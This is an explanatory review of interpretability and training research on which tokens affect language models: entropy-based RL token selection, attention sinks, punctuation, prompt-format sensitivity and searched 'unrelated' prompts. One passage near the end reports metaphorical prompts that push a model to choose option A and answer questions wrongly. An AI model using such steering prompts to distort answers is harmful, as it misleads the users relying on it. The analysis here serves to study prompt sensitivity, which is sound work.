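Suppose a model has only two possible next tokens. If it gives them probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, the entropy is 0.008. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.673, close to the maximum of 0.693 for an even split. In about a million tokens of reasoning by the model Qwen3-8B, more than half of the positions had an entropy below 0.01, so the next token was nearly certain. Only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672, which means the model was at least about as undecided as in the 0.6 and 0.4 case.

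Among frequent tokens, those with the highest average entropy were mostly words that connect steps of an argument or open a new one, such as "wait", "however", "thus", "because" and "suppose". Those with the lowest were word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. Wang and colleagues call the positions where the model is uncertain forks, because the choice there can change the direction of the solution. Making the model's choices more random at these positions improved its scores, within limits, while doing so at the other positions could make its output nonsensical.

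They then trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, once with updates from every token and once with updates from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The table shows percentage accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and average percentage accuracy across six sets of mathematics problems.

| Model size | AIME 2024: all tokens | AIME 2024: top 20% | AIME 2025: all tokens | AIME 2025: top 20% | Six-test average: all tokens | Six-test average: top 20% |
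|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 33.3 | 34.6 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| 14 billion | 45.2 | 50.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| 32 billion | 55.8 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 56.7 | 66.6 | 70.7 |

Training on only 20% of the tokens did not harm the smallest model and improved the two larger ones. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on only the other 80% gave much worse results.

The first finding is less surprising given that a confident prediction produces little gradient, as in ordinary training. The gradient on a chosen token's logit is 400 times as large at a probability of 0.6 as at 0.999. The model was nearly certain of more than half of the tokens, so they would have contributed little to training anyway. This doesn't explain why the larger models did better without the low-entropy tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest that updates from them make a model settle too early on one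 way of solving problems. In their experiments, the model's average entropy stayed highest when they used about 20% of the tokens.

The gains should be interpreted with some caution. AIME has 30 questions a year, so the largest gain, 11 points, is about three more correct answers. On two of the other tests, the 32-billion model gained about half a point or less. The solutions also became longer, by nearly a quarter on average for that model, which may explain some of the improvement. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another family, also did better with the top 20%, but it scored so low either way that Wang and colleagues consider this result less convincing.

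Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, argue instead that ignoring the other, low-entropy tokens may make training unstable. They keep these tokens and penalize large changes to the model's predictions at those positions. They report better results than other entropy-based methods on models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. Their method also presents the problems in order of difficulty, so the advantage may not come only from how it treats tokens. Both groups agree that low-entropy tokens can reduce the variety of a model's outputs, but they disagree on whether the model can still learn something useful from them.

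### What a reader would make of these tokens

Readers can see and name nearly all the tokens in these experiments, since they are ordinary pieces of text. The three cases differ in whether a reader would accept a token's content as a reason for its effect on training.

Rare words are hard for a language model to learn, but probably not because of what they mean. A rare word often gives a reader more information about a passage than "the" does, but barcodes and random numbers gave the same pattern. A count of how often each word occurs therefore predicts the difficulty without any knowledge of what the words mean.

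Only some of the text associated with loss spikes looks odd to people. A person who saw the same few tokens repeated dozens of times would notice immediately, and might well agree that a model should not learn from the passage. "Commandery" appeared in a sentence with nothing odd about it, even though the model's prediction there was absurd.

The tokens that matter most in reinforcement learning come closest to driving training because of what they mean to people. A teacher marking a proof would also pay attention to "suppose" and "however", because they show where an argument is going. But Wang and colleagues selected positions by the model's uncertainty and looked at the words afterwards, so "however" counts only where the model might have written something else. None of these experiments compared a model trained on a fixed list of connecting words, whatever their entropy, with one trained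 on equally uncertain positions that hold other words. If the uncertain positions worked just as well without the connecting words, the meaning of those words would be incidental here too.

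## Whether meaning decides what sways a language model's answers

Some tokens in a prompt affect a trained language model's answer much more than others. Attention gives every token a numerical weight, but these weights are an unreliable way to find the influential tokens, because the largest ones often go to the first token of the text, whatever that token is.

### Attention and attention sinks

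Attention is how a transformer moves information from one token to another. Each layer contains several attention heads. From each token's internal state, a head computes a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. To update a token, the head compares that token's query q with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens. Softmax then turns the results into weights:

weight on token j = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

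where d is the number of entries in a key and the sum runs over all the tokens compared. The head's output is the sum of the tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight.

The attention weights always add up to 1, so a head must distribute all of its attention even when no earlier token is useful. Much of it often goes to an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. If the first token has a score of 10 and 1,000 other tokens have a score of 0, the first token gets 22,026 / 23,026 of the weight, or 96%. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a model with 15 billion parameters in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average, and 83% in one layer.

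Tokens that act as attention sinks often also have massive activations, meaning that a few entries in their internal state are hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how the two arise together in the Llama and Qwen model families.

### How a token becomes a sink

The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so in every head it attends to itself with a weight of 1. Attention then amounts to multiplying the token's vector by a matrix that is the same in every prompt. In the trained models, this turns the vector towards one direction, s.

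Sun and colleagues placed every token in each model's vocabulary at the start of a text. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of them developed massive activations, depending on the model, but the same tokens rarely did so in later positions. The few exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed from their random starting values. Whether a token develops massive activations therefore depends on its position rather than its meaning.

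Full stops and line breaks can become sinks in the middle of a text. Their embeddings closely match the multipliers in the early normalisation layers, which makes their vectors unusually large and leads many heads to put most of their weight on the token itself. The model then processes the full stop almost like a first token, and the same fixed multiplication turns its vector towards s.

An early feed-forward block, which processes each token separately after attention, does the amplifying. In Llama 2 7B, it is in the second of 32 layers. The block multiplies two weighted sums of its input. For a few output entries, the two sums are almost proportional, so their product is close to a square:

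output ≈ λ × (s · h)²

where h is the token's normalised vector and λ is very large. A token with a tenth as much of s in its vector gets only a hundredth of the output, so the few tokens that point closely along s grow far more than the rest. Each block adds its output to the token's internal state, so the huge entries remain until a block near the end of the network adds roughly equal and opposite values.

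Normalisation then removes almost everything specific to the token. Before each attention step, the model rescales the vector:

normalised h = √D × h / ‖h‖

where D is the number of entries and ‖h‖ is the vector's length. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, of which two are 3,000 and 1,500 and the rest are about 1. After normalisation, the two large entries are about 57 and 29, and the rest are about 0.02. Another token with the same large entries and completely different small ones would end up with almost the same vector. The large entries do keep nearly the same ratio from one token to another, so all tokens with massive activations have nearly the same key.

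In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this constant key than to the other keys, so the sink receives a large attention weight in every text. The sink's value vector is computed from the same near-constant vector, so it adds almost the same vector to the head's output whether the sink token is "The" or "Paris".

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) also traced massive activations to a single early layer. Their main example was Qwen3-4B, which has no special token to mark the start of a text. After that layer, the first token's internal state was nearly identical across inputs from different tasks.

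### Models without sinks

To test whether models need sinks or massive activations, Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion weights from scratch, changing one part of the design or training at a time. They measured performance by perplexity, which is *e* to the power of the average loss, so lower is better. The sink ratio measures how common sinks are among the attention heads.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
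|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Adjustable gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Loss counted only after about 1,000 tokens of text | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Extra normalisation limits how much any block can add to a token's state, which keeps massive activations from building up. The bounded function limits each entry separately, so it cannot turn a few huge entries into a near-constant vector. Attention sinks remained after both changes because the models learned other ways to distinguish the first token.

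The gate multiplies a head's output by a number calculated from the current token, which can switch the head off. With this gate, sinks almost disappeared, but a gate that did not depend on the text left the sink ratio at 41.3%. Sinks therefore seem to be a substitute way to switch off a head that has nothing to contribute, by putting its attention on a token that adds little information. Counting the loss only late in the text also removed most sinks, although the massive activations grew tenfold. Sun and colleagues infer that sinks help heads ignore distant text when the nearby words are enough to predict the next one.

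These models learned to work without sinks from the beginning, but a model that has already been trained may depend on them. Rizwan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a trained model's perplexity rose by orders of magnitude when the first few tokens of a long text dropped out of its memory. Keeping four of those tokens prevented this. The researchers who studied Qwen3-4B recommend weakening sinks instead of removing them. When they masked some of the entries that feed the sink, the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, rose from 53.8% to 54.3% with no further training.

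A model may need a token in a certain position even when almost any token would work there, so a large attention weight on that token is not evidence that its content matters.

A token can affect a model's answer even when it receives little attention. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) inserted a long row of slashes before mathematics questions. Each slash received almost no attention, but together they took some attention away from the other tokens and added roughly the same vector to every token's state. Scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 0.3 to 2.6 points across six models. The smallest gain is only one or two problems, and the effect varied with the number, kind and position of the inserted tokens. The researchers obtained similar gains by directly enlarging near-zero activations without changing the prompt, which supports their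 view that the slashes help by changing the model's internal activity.

### What full stops and question marks carry

A full stop could also matter because the model has stored information about the preceding sentence there. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, tested this with small models trained to answer "true", "false" or "unknown" to questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?"

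One experiment set the internal states of chosen tokens to zero at one layer, then ran the rest of the model. Punctuation counts as necessary at that layer if accuracy collapses without it, and as sufficient if accuracy stays high when only the punctuation remains. Full stops and question marks together were both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, but in only one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and in none of Gemma's.

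The result for GPT-2 may have more to do with position than with punctuation. In the example, the question mark is the last token, and a model of this kind computes its answer from the last position, so information has to reach that position by the final layers whatever the token is. Setting states to zero also creates activity that did not occur in training, a problem shared by masked images. In one layer of GPT-2, keeping only the question mark gave high accuracy, but accuracy fell as the researchers restored more of the other words while leaving the full stops at zero.

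In another experiment, they swapped internal states instead of setting them to zero. They took the internal state of the full stop after a sentence such as "Ben is purple" and used it to replace that of the full stop after "Dave is nice". If the full stop's state summarizes its sentence, the model should answer as if the second sentence were "Ben is purple". In the DeepSeek model, answers matched the sentence the state came from about 20% of the time in most layers, but about 60% of the time in layer 4. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4, while Gemma's answers hardly changed.

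In some models, then, a full stop matters because of the words before it. A sink plays a different role, since its near-constant vector cannot carry much information about a sentence. Chauhan and colleagues studied only three models, which they had fine-tuned on one kind of reasoning, and the models differ too much to support a general rule about punctuation.

### The format of a prompt

People would also expect the layout of a prompt to have little effect on the answer. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, started the systematic study of this question. They varied capital letters, spacing, the punctuation after labels such as "Passage", and the style of option labels, such as (A) or [A]. The instructions, examples and questions stayed the same. For each task they calculated

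spread = accuracy with the best format − accuracy with the worst format

Across 53 tasks, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst of only ten randomly chosen prompt formats was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Using larger models, adding examples to the prompt and training models to follow instructions did not eliminate these gaps. For GPT-3.5, the median gap was 6.4 points and the largest was 56.

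No format was best for every model. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other model led by at least two points in another format 14% of the time. A comparison that uses a single format can therefore rank two models wrongly.

### Whether scoring creates the effect

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. Many tests compare only the probabilities of the permitted answers, not the text the model would have written. Others search the response for an exact string. A correct answer in an unexpected form can then count as wrong, and changing the format can affect how often this happens.

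Researchers tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when they scored it by comparing the probabilities of the options, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation was 0.5 points when another language model judged whether each written response matched the correct answer. Using the judge also made the rankings of four open models more consistent across templates, raising the average correlation from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, an automatic scorer that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

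This is a serious objection to the largest figures of Sclar and colleagues, who mainly compared the probabilities of valid options. It makes a spread of 76 points poor evidence that the model can give the right answer in one format and not in another. The effect is still real for anyone who uses a model to compare probabilities, for example to sort documents by the probability of a label.

A model's answers can also change between templates even when its average score doesn't. Suppose a model answers questions 1 to 80 out of 100 correctly with one template, and questions 11 to 90 with another. It scores 80% both times, but its correctness differs on 20 questions. In Hua and colleagues' study, human checkers found that correctness was the same under all 12 templates for only 73% of questions. For GPT-4.1-mini on mathematics problems, the figure was 68%. The models always chose the most probable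 token, so random sampling should not explain these differences.

Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, found that a model's measured sensitivity to wording can depend on how its answers are scored. After fine-tuning on product searches, Qwen3-8B seemed more sensitive when it wrote its answers freely, but not when Choi compared the probabilities of the two labels. More than 99.8% of the written answers were valid labels, so invalid answers cannot account for the difference.

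### How sensitive newer models are, and what training changes

On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 templates was about half a point for GPT-4.1-mini and between half a point and two points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, depending on the judge. Both models date from early 2025, so these results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

In at least one newer model family, larger models are less sensitive to how an instruction is worded. Choi gave Qwen3 models several paraphrases of an instruction to judge whether a passage answered a search query. Sensitivity to the wording fell sharply as the models grew from 1.7 to 8 billion weights. Fine-tuning on the task with a single fixed instruction reduced it by a further 54% to 71% in the two smaller models, but made no reliable difference in the largest.

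In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) looked at individual examples in four models. On average, 54% of the variation came from the interaction between the wording and the example, so a wording that helped with one question could hurt with another. Searching for the best overall wording does little to reduce this variation.

A common remedy is to train on several wordings of each instruction. Sadrieh found that the wordings' gradients often conflict. For 57% of the weights, at least two wordings had gradients of opposite sign. Sadrieh's methods first discard some gradient entries, either the smallest ones or a random selection, and then average only those with the dominant sign. If three wordings have gradients of 3, 2 and −1 for a weight and none is discarded, the result is 2.5, whereas the ordinary average is 1.3. These methods nearly halved the variation on individual examples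 when all of a model's weights were trained, with little loss of accuracy. Adding more wordings without these methods was better for average accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, studied why prompts with the same meaning lead to different outputs. If two prompts have internal states h₀ and h₁ at some layer, the difference in the log probability of the next token is at most about

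‖gradient at h₀‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the two states grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. An image classifier, by contrast, brings images of the same class closer together for much of its depth. When Liu and Chu forced the two states to be the same at one layer, the outputs became more alike, but this was almost guaranteed because the inputs to later layers then differed much less.

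The template also usually affected the logits more than the question did. This is less worrying than it sounds, because a template often determines whether the next token should be a letter, a number or the start of a sentence. It should therefore change the logits of many tokens, while the question may only have to determine which of four letters is correct.

### Prompts that seem unrelated to the task

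In all these experiments, the prompts at least described the task. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for prompts that seemed to have nothing to do with it but still improved accuracy. The search had five steps:

1. Qwen3.5-27B writes 24 candidate prompts, with instructions to avoid the subject of the test.
2. A filter rejects any prompt that contains a forbidden word.
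3. The model under test answers training questions with each remaining prompt.
4. Qwen3.5-27B writes 24 variations on the five best prompts, which go through the same filter and test. This step runs three times.
5. The best candidates answer a separate set of validation questions, and the winner goes on to the final test.

The forbidden words included "number", "equation" and "calculate" for mathematics, "diagnosis" and "patients" for medical questions, and "clues" for murder mysteries. The instructions to Qwen3.5-27B also ruled out general encouragement, such as telling the model to be correct or precise. The resulting prompts were mostly short, strange stories. The winning prompt for Qwen3.5-27B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, describes an archivist who burns a scroll until only one symbol survives.

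The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, medicine, science, general knowledge and murder mysteries. The step-by-step prompt is a standard way to ask a model to reason before it answers. PromptWizard is a program that searches for good prompts, which can describe the task.

| Model | Unrelated prompt for each benchmark | One unrelated prompt for all | Step-by-step prompt | PromptWizard |
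|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 42.7% | 41.1% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.7% | 34.3% | 35.9% | 34.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.8% | 53.6% | 49.4% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 73.2% | 73.3% | 59.8% | 68.0% |

PromptWizard is a fairer comparison than the step-by-step prompt, because the unrelated prompts were found by searching dozens of candidates using labelled questions, while the step-by-step prompt was not tuned this way. The unrelated prompts beat PromptWizard for three of the four models. For the two smallest models, they were no better than the best standard prompt, so the result for Qwen3.5-27B is the striking one.

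### Whether short answers explain the gains

Response length is the most likely explanation for much of that result. Batorski and colleagues cut off every response at 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. A model that reasons step by step about a hard problem may well run out of space before it states an answer. Many of the winning prompts discourage long responses. The burnt scroll story, for instance, includes the instruction "Keep your words minimal and heavy".

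The single best prompt for Qwen3.5-27B describes a filter that "removes all conversational elements, context, and justification" and leaves only the answer. It is a plain request for a short answer, with hardly any story, and it averaged 73.3%, as high as the seven separate prompts. It passed the word filter because it names no subject, but it is obviously relevant to how the model should respond.

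The individual benchmarks fit this explanation. With the step-by-step prompt, Qwen3.5-27B scored 33% on both MATH500 (competition math problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions, on which guessing gives 25%). With unrelated prompts, it scored 46% on MATH500 and 54% on GPQA. On OpenBookQA, whose elementary science questions need little working, it scored about 96% with either kind of prompt.

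Batorski and colleagues also tried prompts made mostly of gibberish. With these, Qwen3.5-27B reached 55.2% accuracy on GPQA, slightly more than with the stories. The researchers conclude that structure alone can improve performance. But the gibberish still contained a few readable instructions. The example they print includes "No extra text" and "Do not write more", so it still asked for brevity even without the story.

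The paper considers a different explanation based on length, that longer prompts might work better. PromptWizard's prompts were nearly three times as long as the unrelated ones, so prompt length does not explain the gains. Response length might explain them, but the paper does not report it. A direct test would raise the limit on response length, add a request for brevity to the standard prompts, and count how many answers the limit cuts off.

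Brevity is probably not the only explanation. The winning prompt for Qwen3.5-27B on MATH500 is an instruction to describe a scribe working by candlelight, with no clear request for a short response. It scored 46%, compared with 34% for the best of seven standard prompts, although the test had only about 100 problems. In another experiment, Qwen3.5-0.8B scored close to chance on murder mysteries when the prompt specified only the answer format, and did better with the full story. One of the parts that helped was an instruction to file the one matching card out of four, which resembles answering a multiple-choice question.

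The word filter has this weakness in general, because it blocks particular words rather than meanings. The researchers also compared the prompts with descriptions of the tasks, using the average internal state for each text, and found the prompts about as dissimilar to the descriptions as random prompts were. That check could easily miss a metaphor for choosing one option or a request to be brief. Measuring accuracy with the random prompts would have been a better control.

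Metaphors can steer Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model tested. Batorski and colleagues searched for metaphorical prompts that would make models always choose option A. One describes a sentinel in a cave, where only the first breath makes a visible cloud. With such prompts, Qwen3.5-27B chose A on 99.7% of GPQA questions, compared with 92.2% when told directly to pick the first answer. With gibberish, it chose A on only 56.7%, so the meaning of the story mattered here. Metaphors for prime numbers worked far less well. Only 15.4% of the model's answers were prime, compared with 65.7% after a direct instruction.

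The GPQA result is weak evidence that these prompts steer models towards wrong answers. Qwen3.5-27B was wrong on 72.2% of the questions, but random guessing would be wrong on 75%. The OpenBookQA result is stronger evidence, because the model was wrong on 81% of questions that it could normally answer.

### Whether the prompts transfer

If an unrelated prompt improved reasoning in general, it should also work on other tests and models. Batorski and colleagues checked this with the prompts they had found for OLMo-3-7B. The GSM8K prompt gave OLMo 89.7% accuracy on that test. With the same prompt, Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 37.8%, well below the 53.2% it reached with its own. Llama-3.2-1B scored only about two points lower with OLMo's prompt than with its own.

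Prompts transferred well between tests whose answers had the same form. OLMo scored 84.8% on GSM8K with its prompt for MATH500, and both tests require a mathematical answer. Its prompt for MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test, gave 14.2% on GSM8K, and Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 0.1% with it. The multiple-choice prompts that Batorski and colleagues print all end with an instruction to give the letter of an option. If the MedQA prompt ends the same way, a model that follows it will fail almost every arithmetic problem, however well it reasons.

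They interpret the poor transfer as a sign that each prompt depends on quirks of one model and one test. Some prompts may, but answer format is a simpler explanation for the worst failures. It also fits the fact that the single prompt for Qwen3.5-27B, which allows either an option or a value as the answer, worked on all seven benchmarks.

### Position, wording and content

Three changes to a prompt can help show why part of it matters. In the question about Harry, "Harry" is the first token, so it may receive a great deal of attention in every layer that has sinks. If every "Harry" becomes "Anne", the attention and the answer should both stay much the same. That part of the token's importance comes from the model's internal workings.

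Changing the question from "Is Harry round?" to "Would you say that Harry is round?" leaves the facts and the correct answer the same. If the model's answer changes from "true" to "unknown", it has been affected by wording that should make no difference. A tester has to check that the answer itself changed, not just its form, and repeat the test on many questions, because the same wording may help with some and hurt with others.

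Finally, suppose we change "Tall people are round" to "Tall people are quiet". The correct answer is now "unknown", and a model that switches to it has responded to the content for a good reason. A model that still answers "true" has ignored the content, like the model that answered "France" to a nonsense question with a familiar sentence pattern.

A token can matter in more than one of these ways. "Harry" may be an attention sink because it comes first, and also be the name that connects the fact to the question. Its attention weight combines both effects, so changing the text is more informative than looking at the weights. An instruction such as "do not explain" contains no information about Harry, but its meaning can still reasonably affect the score when the test cuts off long answers.
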